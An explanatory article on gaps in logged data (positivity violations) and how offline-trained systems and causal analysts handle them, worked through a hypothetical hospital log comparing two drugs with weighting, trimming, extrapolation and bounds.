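# Gaps in logged data: how they limit offline-trained AI systems, and whether they can be used for safety

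## What is a gap in logged data?

A machine learning system trains offline when it learns from a fixed set of records. These records often form a log, which lists situations, the actions somebody took in them and the outcomes that followed. Hospital treatment records and recordings from a fleet of human-driven cars are both logs. A gap is a combination of situation and action for which the log holds few examples or none. Gaps are usually a problem, because a system trained on the log may later have to make decisions that the log covers poorly or not at all. Some AI developers also create gaps on purpose by removing dangerous material from a model's training text, hoping the model will then lack the corresponding abilities.

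Offline reinforcement learning is the field that deals most directly with logs. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take, usually by repeatedly acting, receiving a reward and adjusting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the learner trains on a fixed dataset instead. Some rule for choosing actions, possibly an unknown one, produces the dataset once. The learner doesn't interact with the environment during training and goes into use only afterward. This is attractive in medicine and driving, where trial and error is expensive and can hurt people.

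A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The logging policy is the policy that produced the actions in the log, such as a doctor's habits or an earlier program. The target policy is the one whose results somebody wants to predict or improve. A policy's value is the average outcome of following it.

Each log entry records the outcome of only the action taken. If a doctor gave a patient drug A, the log shows how that patient did on A but not how they would have done on drug B. A system can learn to copy the doctor without the missing result, but improving on the doctor requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such counterfactual questions among the field's basic difficulties, along with coverage, which is how well the log represents the situations and actions that the new policy would reach.

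### A hospital with two drugs

Take a hospital log of 1,000 patients, 800 with a mild form of some illness and 200 with a severe form.

| Condition | Drug | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 400 | 75% |
| Mild | B | 400 | 80% |
| Severe | A | 200 | 40% |
| Severe | B | 0 | no data |

Comparing overall recovery rates makes B look better than it is, because all the severe patients were on A, and severe patients recover less often whatever they take. Of the 600 patients on A, 380 (63%) recovered, compared with 320 (80%) of the 400 on B. That is a difference of 17 points, but among mild patients the difference is only five. Severity is a confounder here, meaning it influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

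Statisticians define the comparison precisely using potential outcomes. Each patient has two, the result on A and the result on B, and the causal effect of choosing B over A is the difference between them. We can never observe both for the same patient. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) calls this "the fundamental problem of causal inference", a name the statistician Paul Holland gave it in 1986. Any causal conclusion drawn from a log therefore depends on assumptions about how the recorded outcomes relate to the missing ones.

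### Three conditions for reading cause from a log

Consistency means that the logged outcome for a patient on drug B equals that patient's potential outcome under B. It can fail if "drug B" covers two different doses, or if some patients stopped taking it after a day. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) uses the example of a fictitious prenatal programme that some hospitals only partly carry out, so their death rates do not correspond to the programme as designed.

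No unmeasured confounding, also called exchangeability, requires that among patients with the same recorded situation, here the same severity, the choice of drug was unrelated to their potential outcomes, as if it had been made at random. If doctors gave B to the mild patients who looked sturdier, and the log doesn't record sturdiness, the 80% overstates how good B is.

Positivity, also called overlap, requires that every action of interest had some chance of happening in every kind of situation:

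P(action = a | situation = s) > 0, for every action a of interest and every situation s that occurs.

The probability in this formula is called the propensity score. For drug B, it is 0.5 among mild patients and, based on the log, zero among severe patients.

In *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025) state the same three conditions in terms of actions and rewards, as the basis for learning policies from logs. Labrecque adds a fourth condition, that everything was measured correctly. In the prenatal example, if ten of the fifty hospitals in each group are mislabeled as belonging to the other group, a true difference of 0.3 deaths per thousand births shrinks to a measured difference of 0.18.

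Together the conditions turn an unobservable average into an observable one. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, go through the steps. To find the average outcome if everybody received action a, split the population by situation and weight each group by its size. Within a group, exchangeability lets the patients who received a stand in for those who did not. Consistency then lets their recorded outcomes stand in for potential ones. The result is

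average outcome under a = Σ P(s) × (average recorded outcome among those in s who received a),

where the sum runs over all situations s. If nobody in some situation received a, the second factor is an average over no one and the formula has no answer.

Now compare three policies for the hospital, granting consistency and no unmeasured confounding:

- A for all: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.68
- B for mild, A for severe: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72
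- B for all: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × x = 0.64 + 0.2x

Here x is the recovery rate of severe patients on B, which nobody has observed. Giving everyone B is better than the mixed policy if x is above 0.40 and worse if x is below it, and nothing in the log shows which is true.

The log is enough to work out the mixed policy's value of 0.72, which is higher than the 0.70 the hospital achieved, even though the hospital never followed that policy. A policy needs positivity only for the actions it would itself take. Zivich and colleagues express this in a formula that requires the probability of action a to exceed zero in situations where the policy assigns a. Whether missing data counts as a gap therefore depends on the policy being evaluated. The empty cell doesn't affect the estimate for the mixed policy, but it makes the value of B for all unknowable without further assumptions.

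An analyst faced with such a cell can drop the severe patients and answer only for the rest (trimming), fit a model and extrapolate, or report the range of values consistent with the data (bounds). Offline learners mostly use pessimism, which means scoring actions outside the data cautiously so that the learned policy tends to avoid them. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls pessimism the field's dominant design principle.

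Analysts should not overlook the cell, but it is easy to do. In one version of Labrecque's example, only tertiary hospitals (the large specialised ones) adopted the programme, and it made no difference there. A regression that adjusts for hospital type gives an effect of zero, and a careless reader concludes that the programme does nothing anywhere. The same kind of regression on the drug log would give a five-point advantage for B, without showing that it came entirely from the mild patients.

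Bonvini and colleagues point out that positivity is the only one of the three conditions that researchers can in principle test with data. It concerns situations and actions, which are both in the log, while the other two concern outcomes that nobody saw. Researchers often do not test it. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 never mentioned positivity and 20 reported a check for violations. Studies that used reinforcement learning left the causal assumptions unmentioned more often than studies that used a standard family of epidemiological methods.

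### Impossible or merely rare

A cell can be empty for two reasons. If B damages the kidneys of severely ill patients and the hospital forbids it, their probability of getting B is zero, and the cell would be empty even in a log of a million patients. This is called a structural violation. If doctors do sometimes give B to severely ill patients, but none of the 200 happened to get it, the violation is practical. Practical violations also include cells that have some patients but too few for a stable estimate.

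Structural and practical violations differ in whether they lie within the support, the set of situation-action pairs that the logging process produces with probability above zero. A structural violation lies outside it. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* that the data do not define the average outcome at such a point. A practical violation lies inside the support, so the average outcome is defined and more data would eventually reveal it, but the existing sample gives a poor estimate or none.

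Nobody can tell the two apart by looking at the empty cell. Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with a small table in which one group has fifteen people, all of them treated. The table fits both a population in which nobody in that group can go untreated and one in which each member has a 1% chance of going untreated. They call the sample in the second case unlucky, but with fifteen people the cell would be empty about 86% of the time. The hospital's 200 severe patients are somewhat better evidence. If doctors gave B to 1% of such patients, the log would contain no case of it about 13% of the time; if they gave it to one in a thousand, about 82%. Settling the question requires asking the doctors or reading the hospital's rules.

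Some cases fall in between. Doctors do not give penicillin to patients with a known allergy, except by mistake. The probability of treatment is therefore above zero, but Zivich and colleagues still count the violation as structural, and their definition requires the probability to exceed some small threshold, not just zero.

Any remedy for a structural violation will also handle a practical one, but the reverse does not hold. For example, collecting more data of the same kind is the obvious remedy for a practical violation, where the missing cases are rare, but it does not help with a structural one, where they are impossible.

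### Why richer records make gaps more common

The natural defence against confounding is to record more about each situation, such as adding a column for sturdiness if doctors judged it. But every new column splits the patients into smaller groups, and each group must include patients on both drugs.

In *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively*, a master's thesis at Delft, Hofstede (2026) calculates how many samples are needed to be certain of positivity in a study of a social benefit programme. Seven coarse variables, such as income in three bands and age in five, give 4,320 possible profiles. Each profile needs at least one person with the benefit and one without it, so the study needs at least 8,640 distinct samples. If age is recorded as a continuous number, no finite sample is enough without further assumptions.

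*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that the tension exists even with unlimited data. The more of a doctor's reasons for a prescription the log contains, the better it predicts the prescription, and a perfectly predictable prescription has a propensity score of zero or one. Many estimation methods need strict overlap, meaning propensity scores that stay between some margin η and 1 − η. The paper proves that under this condition no classifier can predict the treatment from the recorded variables with accuracy above 1 − η. So if a program can predict the drug from the chart 99% of the time, strict overlap with a 5% margin does not hold.

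Analysts can also do the opposite and delete columns. *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) lists this among the possible responses, and describes all of them as trading closeness to the original question for something the data can identify. This is a bad trade in the hospital log. Deleting the severity column removes the gap, because all patients then form one group in which 40% received B, but it also brings back the crude comparison of 80% with 63%.

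Adding possible actions multiplies the number of cells, just as adding situations does. Koo and colleagues study mixtures of pesticides in California's Salinas Valley, where exposures to five of the seven classes rise and fall together. Each class is well represented in the data, but a policy that cut one and left the others alone could require combinations that rarely occur. The problem is worse for sequences of decisions, because ten yes-or-no choices in a row allow 1,024 courses of treatment, and the hospital has fewer patients than that.

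### How far training text resembles a log

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This pretraining is offline because the text is fixed and other people wrote it for their own purposes. The text is also a selective record. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an older observation that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common, and that writers seldom state that grass is green. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) notes that books and web pages also generally leave out the intermediate reasoning steps that would help a reader solve a problem.

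But text lacks most of the columns that make the hospital table a log, so researchers who want to treat text as a log have to supply them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) treats a person's writing as data from a human policy. It cuts the text at a random point and treats everything before the cut as the situation and a stretch after it as the action, which meant the researchers had to decide how long that stretch should be. They had no record of anybody accepting or rejecting a suggestion, so they assumed that people would accept the text a person had actually written. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) also constructs its reward, by having the model predict a passage and comparing the prediction with the real one. This reward measures agreement with the text, not whether anything the text describes turned out well.

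Propensities are the hardest column to fill in, because nobody knows how likely the writers of the web were to continue a given passage in a given way. If the situation is the whole preceding passage, almost every long situation occurs once, with one continuation, so nearly every cell is empty. Language models work anyway because they generalise across similar passages. This makes an empty cell in text much weaker evidence of ignorance than the empty cell in the hospital table. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found an early sign of this in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, when they asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that small models exaggerate the slant in what people write down, but the very large models of that time overcame some forms of it.

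Unlike a row in a treatment table, text can also describe experiments and explain their results. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested what a learner can take from such material. They trained an agent purely to imitate an expert. The expert intervened on each of five variables to find out which affected which, then used the answer to push one of them as high as possible. In the training data, one variable, A, never influenced another, B. At test time A did influence B, and the agent discovered the link through its own experiments and earned close to the best possible reward. The agent had learned how to fill a gap, but it could do so only because the test let it intervene, which an analyst with a closed log cannot do.

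Confounding also affects models trained on text. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that models that choose actions by predicting what comes next can mistake their own actions for evidence. Suppose doctors write "give B" mostly when they see that a patient is sturdy, but don't record that observation. If a model trained on their notes writes "give B" itself, it may go on to predict a sturdy patient's recovery. The error does not arise when there is no hidden factor of this kind.

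So the theorems about logs do not apply directly to pretraining text. Guarantees that depend on propensity scores and rewards cannot be used on a collection of web pages, which has neither, and claims about what a model will do in a missing region of its text need separate experiments. The later stages of training are more like the hospital example, because the model often learns from prompts, responses and explicit scores.

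## How do trimming and reweighting deal with a gap?

Inverse propensity weighting reaches the same averages as the group-by-group calculation for the hospital, but does so by counting some patients more than once. Half of the mild patients received B, so each of those 400 counts twice, once for themselves and once for a mild patient who received A. Somebody who had a one-in-ten chance of the drug they got would count ten times. For a log of n entries, the formula is

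estimated value = (1/n) × Σ outcome × (target policy's probability of the logged action ÷ logging policy's probability of it).

This is an example of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating one policy's value from another policy's log. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) notes that most algorithms for learning from logs of one-off decisions use some form of this weighting.

Under the policy of B for mild patients and A for severe ones, mild patients who received B get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Severe patients who received A get a weight of 1, because they were certain to receive it. Mild patients who received A get a weight of zero, because the policy would never have given them A. The estimate is (320 × 2 + 80 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.72, the same as before. This works because, if a share e of the patients in a situation received the action, counting each of them 1/e times brings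 the group back to its full size. If e is zero, no patients received the action, so there is no one to reweight.

### A silent zero

For B for all, the formula gives (320 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 0.64. The true value is 0.64 + 0.2x, where x is the unknown recovery rate of severe patients on B, so the estimate is too low by 0.2x. The calculation produces no error message because no severe patient took B, so the computer never divides by zero. The severe patients, a fifth of the hospital, add nothing to the sum. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* gives the general rule that the size of the bias is the expected reward from the actions that the target policy would take and the logging policy never took. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) repeats this rule.

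Scoring the missing patients as zero is cautious only because the hospital recorded recoveries. If it had recorded failures to recover instead, the 80 mild patients who failed to recover on B would each count twice, giving an estimated failure rate of 0.16 for B for all. That implies a recovery rate of 84%, whereas scoring recoveries from the same log gave 64%. The lower figure is right if no severe patient would recover on B, and the higher one is right if all of them would. A program that minimized the estimated failure rate would choose B for all (0.16) over the mixed policy (0.28), because the log contains no failures among severe patients on B.

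A simple check is to add up the weights. The total should be about 1,000, the number of patients, but here it is 800. A common variant of the method hides this shortfall because it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. It gives 640 ÷ 800 = 0.80, which is labeled as the recovery rate for "B for all" but is actually the rate for mild patients only.

### Two patients in place of two hundred

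Now suppose that 2 of the 200 severe patients did receive B. Their propensity is 0.01, so each gets a weight of 100, and each recovery adds 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.10 to the estimate. The estimate for B for all is therefore 0.64 if neither recovered, 0.74 if one did and 0.84 if both did. The mixed policy is worth about 0.72, so a single recovery is enough to make B for all look better than the mixed policy.

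Large weights at least warn the analyst of a problem. Porter (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, points out that this warning disappears just as the problem gets worse. If severe patients recover on B 40% of the time, the estimate based on two of them has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.07. Without those two patients, the standard error drops to about 0.016, but the estimate is 0.08 too low on average. An analyst who looked only at the standard error would think the log without them was better.

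Standard errors can mislead even when a few patients remain. Porter analysed 401 records of HIV patients starting the drug lopinavir, to see whether certain mutations of the virus made the drug less effective. One mutation appeared in only 1% of the records. Weighting gave an estimated effect of 1.29, on a logarithmic scale of virus levels, with a standard error of 0.14 by the usual formula, which looks like overwhelming evidence of an effect. When Porter re-estimated the standard error by repeatedly resampling the records, it was 1.17. With an error that large, the data contained almost no information about the mutation's effect, not even its direction.

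### Truncating the weights

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights, which statisticians call truncation. *On Adaptive Propensity Score Truncation in Causal Inference* (Ju, Schwab and van der Laan, 2017) describes the usual practice as confining propensities to a fixed range, such as 0.025 to 0.975, or to a range of percentiles. That fixed range raises the propensity of the two severe patients on B to 0.025. Each patient's weight falls from 100 to 40, so one recovery moves the estimate by 0.04 instead of 0.10.

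But two patients with a weight of 40 represent only 80 people, so the other 120 severe patients count as zeros in the sum. The estimate now centres on 0.64 + 0.08x, when the right answer is 0.64 + 0.2x. The question is still, in principle, about everybody on B, but the analyst has accepted a known kind of error in the answer. Porter stresses that this bias does not shrink as the sample grows.

Whether the trade is a good one depends on x, which nobody knows. Truncation reduces the typical total error (the root of the average squared error) from about 0.071 to 0.058 if x is 0.4, but raises it from about 0.059 to 0.100 if x is 0.8. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody can know the best cutoff in advance, since it varies with the data and the estimation method, and they propose an algorithm that chooses it from the data. In Porter's HIV example, truncation cut the estimated effect from 1.29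 to 0.80 but reduced the resampled standard error only from 1.17 to 1.12. In the original log, where no severe patient took B, truncation does nothing because there are no large weights to cap.

### Trimming the population

Trimming the hospital log leaves the 800 mild patients and B's five-point advantage among them. The answer has no bearing on the severe patients.

It may seem wasteful to discard a fifth of the data, but doing so can make the estimate much more precise. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, worked out when. Suppose outcomes vary equally in every cell, with variance σ². In a group of m patients with propensity e, the estimated difference between the two drugs has variance

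σ² ÷ (m × e(1 − e)).

The product e(1 − e) is 0.25 when a group splits evenly between the drugs and 0.0099 when one patient in a hundred gets B. With both groups weighted by their share of the hospital's patients, the variance is 0.8 ÷ 0.25 + 0.2 ÷ 0.0099 = 23.4, in units of σ²/1,000. With only the mild patients, it is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.25) = 5, so dropping the other 200 patients removes almost four-fifths of the variance.

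Crump and colleagues show that, with many kinds of patient, the most precise estimate comes from keeping those for whom 1/(e(1 − e)) is at most twice its average among the patients kept. If that average were 4, the value for mild patients, the limit would be 8, which corresponds to propensities between about 0.15 and 0.85. To spare analysts this calculation, the published version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), recommends a rule of thumb of discarding everyone with an estimated propensity outside 0.1 to 0.9. In the 2006 draft's calculations, across a range of propensity distributions, this rule never gave a variance more than 4% above the best possible. The selection uses only situations and treatments, not outcomes, so an analyst can't use it to pick patients who make a favoured drug look good.

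Their real example uses a well-known dataset on job training. The trainees came from an experiment and the comparison group from a national household survey. In the year before the programme, the trainees had earned about $1,500 on average and the comparison group about $19,000. The optimal rule kept 312 of the 2,675 people and reduced the variance by a factor of about 160,000. A reduction that large mostly shows that the effect for the whole sample could not be usefully estimated.

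Trimming also has some technical drawbacks. Porter warns that a smaller sample can develop new empty cells by chance. When treatment involves a series of decisions, the first drug may affect a patient's condition at the second decision, so dropping patients because of that condition can bias the comparison.

### Weighting by overlap

Trimming has an abrupt cutoff, so a patient with a propensity of 0.11 counts fully while one with 0.09 is dropped. Crump and colleagues also derived a smooth alternative, which weights each kind of patient by e(1 − e). If outcomes vary equally everywhere, no other weighting of the groups gives a more precise estimate. In practice, each individual patient is weighted by the probability that they would have received the other drug. No weight can exceed one, so the weights of 100 cannot arise.

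In the hospital with two severe patients on B, severe patients make up about 1% of the weighted population, compared with 20% of the real one. The variance is 4.95, slightly below the 5 from trimming. If no severe patient took B, their weight is zero and the two methods agree. The reweighted estimate describes a population that gives more weight to patients for whom the doctors might have chosen either treatment. This population may interest doctors because advice would be most useful in those cases, but nobody could list its members.

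A similar approach works when the gap is in the actions. Porter suggests estimating a drug's dose-response curve only over the doses that doctors use routinely, or giving well-covered doses more weight when fitting the curve.

### Changing the policy instead

An analyst can also keep every patient and change which treatments the imagined policy assigns. Porter calls these policies realistic rules. They assign a treatment only to patients whose propensity for it is above some threshold, and give the others a treatment that the data cover. *A practical illustration of the importance of realistic individualized treatment rules* applies the idea to exercise and mortality among the elderly, where a comparison that assumes everybody exercises vigorously makes no sense for people with serious health problems.

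In the hospital, the realistic version of B for all is the mixed policy. It is four points better than A for all (0.72 against 0.68), which is B's five-point advantage among mild patients averaged over all patients. This estimate uses the same evidence as trimming, but it describes a policy the hospital could apply to every patient.

The statistician Edward Kennedy proposed a gentler change in 2019. His incremental interventions multiply everybody's odds of treatment by some number δ, where the odds are the probability of getting the treatment divided by the probability of not getting it. Bonvini and colleagues give the new probability as

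q = δe ÷ (δe + 1 − e).

When e is 0 or 1, q equals e, so patients who could never get the treatment still don't get it, and patients who always got it still do. Unlike trimming, the method doesn't require the analyst to decide who those patients are.

Take δ = 2, which doubles the odds of B. Mild patients go from a probability of 1/2 to 2/3, and severe patients stay at zero. The value of the new policy is

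0.8 × (2/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.75) + 0.2 × 0.40 ≈ 0.707,

up from the 0.70 the hospital achieved. The recovery rate of severe patients on B does not appear anywhere in the calculation. If two severe patients had taken B, each would have a weight of about 2 instead of 100, and one recovery would move the estimate by about 0.002.

Analysts usually try many values of δ and plot the results. As δ grows, the curve for the hospital rises towards 0.72, the value of the mixed policy. The curve would approach the value of giving everyone B if positivity held fully, but here the severe patients' treatment stays the same whatever the value of δ.

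Bonvini and colleagues argue that interventions like this are often closer to what an institution can do. They give the example of studying whether mental health and addiction services help people on probation avoid being arrested again. Courts require some of these people to attend, and others are very unlikely to go. Nobody could make everyone attend or stay away, but a transport subsidy might raise the chances of attending. The estimate would describe a real subsidy only roughly, because a subsidy would not multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. The estimate is also little help in predicting the effect of large changes, so a hospital deciding whether to switch entirely to B learns from the 0.707 only that a small shift toward B would help a little.

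### Moving the goalposts

The obvious objection to all of these methods except truncation is that they replace the original question, what would happen if everyone received B, with an easier one. Crump and colleagues acknowledged this in the title of their draft. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, weighting and restriction both redefine the quantity under study and limit the conclusions to people with enough overlap. The new question also depends on the log. Two hospitals with identical patients but different prescribing habits would trim different people, and could report different effects for the same drug without either having made a mistake. In the job-training data, estimates for the various trimmed and weighted populations differed even in sign, although the standard errors were too large to conclude much from this.

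Crump and colleagues defend trimming by pointing out that researchers already accept a less representative group in exchange for a clean comparison, as randomised trials often do. They do not claim that the people they keep are especially interesting. For some purposes nearly any group will do, such as when a regulator wants to know whether a drug harms anyone at all. They also recommend reporting the narrow estimate alongside the original one.

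Reporting both the original estimate and the narrow one is good advice and answers much of the objection, but it works only for practical violations. In a structural gap there is no original estimate to report, so an analyst can at most give a range of possible values alongside the narrow one.

How much is lost also depends on why the cell is empty. If B damages the kidneys of severely ill patients, no doctor needs to know x, and the hospital should have asked about the effect among mild patients in the first place. Porter makes the same argument about treatments that are unsafe for certain patients. But if doctors avoided B for severe patients only out of habit, and the hospital is now considering it for them, then trimming has removed the very patients the hospital needs to learn about. A precise answer about mild patients is still useful, as long as nobody applies it to severe patients.

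Petersen and colleagues want analysts to make this trade systematically instead of case by case. Porter, one of those colleagues, describes a procedure in which the analyst lists a family of questions, from the original to versions that depend less and less on the gap, for example by trimming at stricter and stricter cutoffs. For each question, the analyst simulates data from a model fitted to the log and measures how far the estimates are from the simulation's true answer. The analyst then chooses the question closest to the original whose error stays below a limit set beforehand. Porter calls the simulated error optimistic because the fitted models describe the simulated world well, so a low error does not prove that the gap is harmless.

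### Deploying a policy checked on a trimmed log

Suppose the hospital builds a program to recommend drugs and tests it on the trimmed log. The test supports its recommendations only for mild patients, but the program can still recommend drugs for severe patients, in the same format and with no sign that the test didn't cover them. So the hospital needs a second rule to identify patients outside the tested population and pass them to a doctor.

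That rule is hard to write if the analyst trimmed by propensity score. A doctor or patient can't tell from "propensity below 0.1" who was left out. Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* and offer a method that describes the excluded group in terms of the recorded variables. The method splits the population on the variable where treated and untreated patients differ most, then repeats this within each part. It then marks the parts where nearly everyone received the same treatment and gives no estimate for them. In the hospital log, one split on severity would be enough, and the rule would simply be not to use the program for severe patients.

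The hospital also has to decide what happens to the patients the program hands over to doctors. If the doctors keep giving them A, as they did in the log, the program and the doctors together should achieve the mixed policy's 0.72. If the handover delays treatment, or the doctors start trying something new, the hospital can no longer predict the result from the log. Deferring can also remove most of the system's usefulness. If the optimal trimming rule for the job-training data had been used to decide when to defer, the system would have turned away 88% of the people in the sample.

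A rule of this kind can miss patients unlike anyone in the log. If the log contains only adults, a tree that splits on severity will still sort a child with a mild case into the mild group, and the program will recommend B.

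## When can one extrapolate into a gap, and how wide are the bounds?

To keep the severe patients in the study, an analyst needs a value for x, their recovery rate on B. One way to get it is to fit a model to the three cells that have patients and predict the fourth. An additive model assumes that severity and drug each shift the recovery rate by a fixed amount. In the log, mild patients' recovery rate is five points higher on B, so the model predicts 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 for severe patients on B. Giving B to everyone would then have a value of 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.73, just above the mixed policy's 0.72.

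That one-point lead comes from the model, which applies B's effect on mild patients to severe ones. The two policies differ only in what severe patients get, so the lead is 0.2 times B's estimated effect on them. If mild patients had done two points worse on B than on A, the same model would have ranked giving B to everyone below giving B to mild patients and A to severe ones, even with identical records for every severe patient.

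Other models give other values of x. If B multiplies the recovery rate by 80/75, x is 0.43. If it multiplies the odds of recovery by a constant, as a simple logistic regression assumes, x is 0.47, and if it cuts the failure rate by a fifth, x is 0.52. All three models favour B for all, but only because they assume that a drug that helps mild patients also helps severe ones. A model with an interaction term, which lets B's effect change with severity, can produce any x. If the effect is ten points lower in severe patients than the additive model assumes, x is 0.35 and B for all is worth 0.71, less than the mixed policy. All of these models fit the three observed cells perfectly, so no test of fit can distinguish between them. The additive model's standard error for x, about 0.045, reflects only chance variation in those cells, not the possibility that the model is wrong.

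The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng argued in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006) that answers to what-if questions far from the data depend mostly on modelling assumptions, even when the model fits the observed data well. They proposed first checking whether the question lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. Prediction is interpolation inside the hull and extrapolation outside it.

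### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Prediction is easier to defend when a cell is empty by chance and similar patients surround it. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (Zhu, Mitra and Roy, 2021) gives the example of a sample in which no man aged 35 to 45 happens to receive a treatment. An analyst could learn about these men from younger and older men who did receive it. But filling the gap with an additive linear regression requires strong assumptions and may understate the uncertainty there.

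Zhu and colleagues use a Gaussian process instead, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Their model is

outcome = μ(s) + Δ(s) × treatment + noise,

where μ(s) is the expected outcome without treatment in situation s and Δ(s) is the effect of treatment there. Before seeing data, the model assumes that effects are probably close to zero, with a typical size η, and that patients with similar characteristics have similar effects. A second number, the length scale l, sets how quickly this similarity fades with distance.

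They work out the case of one treated and one untreated patient a distance d apart. The variance of the estimated effect for the untreated patient is

η² × [1 − η²/(σ² + η²) × exp(−d²/l²)],

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If σ equals η, this comes to 0.50η² when the patients are identical, 0.82η² when they are one length scale apart and 0.99η² at two. Far from the data, then, the model goes back to what it assumed at the start.

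The hospital example gives a rough illustration, with mild patients at severity 0, severe patients at 1, η at ten percentage points and l at 1. The five-point advantage among mild patients then implies an advantage of about three points among severe patients, with a standard deviation of eight points. If l is 0.5, the predicted advantage is less than one point and the standard deviation is ten. In both cases the standard deviation is much larger than the predicted advantage, so the ranking of the two policies is close to a guess.

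The width of this uncertainty still depends partly on an assumption. Zhu and colleagues let the data influence η and l, which works when both treatments appear at many points. In the hospital log, both treatments appear at only one severity, so nobody can learn from it how quickly B's advantage changes with severity.

### Bounds with no assumption about x

The analyst can also bound the value of B for all without predicting x. Because x is a recovery rate, it lies between 0 and 1, so the value lies between 0.64 and 0.84. The economist Charles Manski introduced such bounds in 1990. Their width is the share of patients in the gap, times the probability that the policy gives them the untried drug, times the range of possible outcomes. Here the width is 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. Reweighting produced the same two endpoints, one when the hospital scored recoveries and the other when it scored failures.

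This range contains both the mixed policy's 0.72 and the 0.68 of A for all, so we can't tell whether B for all is better or worse than either. Such bounds are more useful for policies that enter the gap only a little. If the hospital gives B to every mild patient and to a random tenth of the severe ones, the value is between 0.712 and 0.732, at most 0.008 below the mixed policy's. This policy would also start to fill the empty cell with data on severe patients given B.

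### Bounds from smoothness

A weaker assumption than a full model is that similar patients have similar recovery rates. The Lipschitz condition makes this precise by requiring the recovery rate to change by at most some constant L per unit of distance between patients. If mild is 0 and severe is 1, the recovery rates of the two groups on B differ by at most L. The rate for mild patients is 0.80, so the rate for severe patients, x, is at least 0.80 − L.

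| Assumption | Severe patients on B | Value of B for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| L = 0.5 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| L = 0.4 | 0.40 to 1 | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| L = 0.3 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.74 to 0.84 |

At L = 0.3, B for all beats the mixed policy whatever the value of x. At L = 0.5, the range includes values on both sides of 0.72, so we can't tell which policy is better. This change occurs at L = 0.4.

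We can't tell from the log which L is right, because it records recovery on B at only one severity. Recovery on A falls by 0.35 between mild and severe patients. Using that figure as L for B gives a lower bound of 0.73, which matches the additive model's point estimate. The additive prediction is therefore the worst case if severity reduces recovery on B by no more than it does on A.

Other kinds of knowledge can narrow the range. If severe patients are no more likely than mild ones to recover on B, x is at most 0.80, and the upper end drops from 0.84 to 0.80. This doesn't help a cautious hospital much, since its decision depends on the lower end.

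Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turn the idea into a general method for off-policy evaluation. They estimate the covered part of a policy's value by ordinary reweighting and bound the rest. For an uncovered person i, the lower bound is

the largest value, over all covered people j, of (predicted outcome for j) − L × (distance between i and j).

The upper bound adds the distance term and takes the smallest value, because each covered person limits how far i's outcome can differ from theirs and the tightest limit applies. Uncovered people never tighten each other's bounds, so computing the bounds requires only the distances between pairs of people, not solving a large optimisation problem. The paper proves that, under the smoothness assumption, even unlimited data from the same logging policy could not give narrower bounds.

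### What data can show about L

Data can prove that an L is too small. Khan and colleagues showed this using 1,299 yeast records in four classes, where an action was a guess at the class and the outcome was whether the guess was right. Their logging policy never made guesses to which a fitted model assigned less than 5% probability, and they evaluated a policy that sometimes did. Every sample of 3,000 or more contradicted L = 1, because predicted outcomes in the covered region already changed faster than it allows. L = 2 passed in over 99% of samples of 5,000 but in only about 11% of samples of 10,000. Values of 3 and above always passed. With L = 3 and 10,000 records, the bounds contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 97% of trials.

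Passing this check doesn't prove that L is large enough, because outcomes may change faster inside the gap than outside it. This is a real danger when the gap exists because people expected harm there. If doctors stop prescribing B at the severity where it begins to damage the kidneys, the recovery rate falls steeply just where the records end, and the slope among covered patients is a poor guide to how steeply. It is more plausible that outcomes change smoothly across the gap when habit, cost or chance created it.

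Khan and colleagues therefore advise against fixing L in advance. They suggest working out how smooth outcomes would have to be to justify a given decision, then asking whether that is plausible. The hospital would ask its doctors whether severity could reduce recovery on B by more than 40 points, because they can discuss that but few would have an opinion about a Lipschitz constant.

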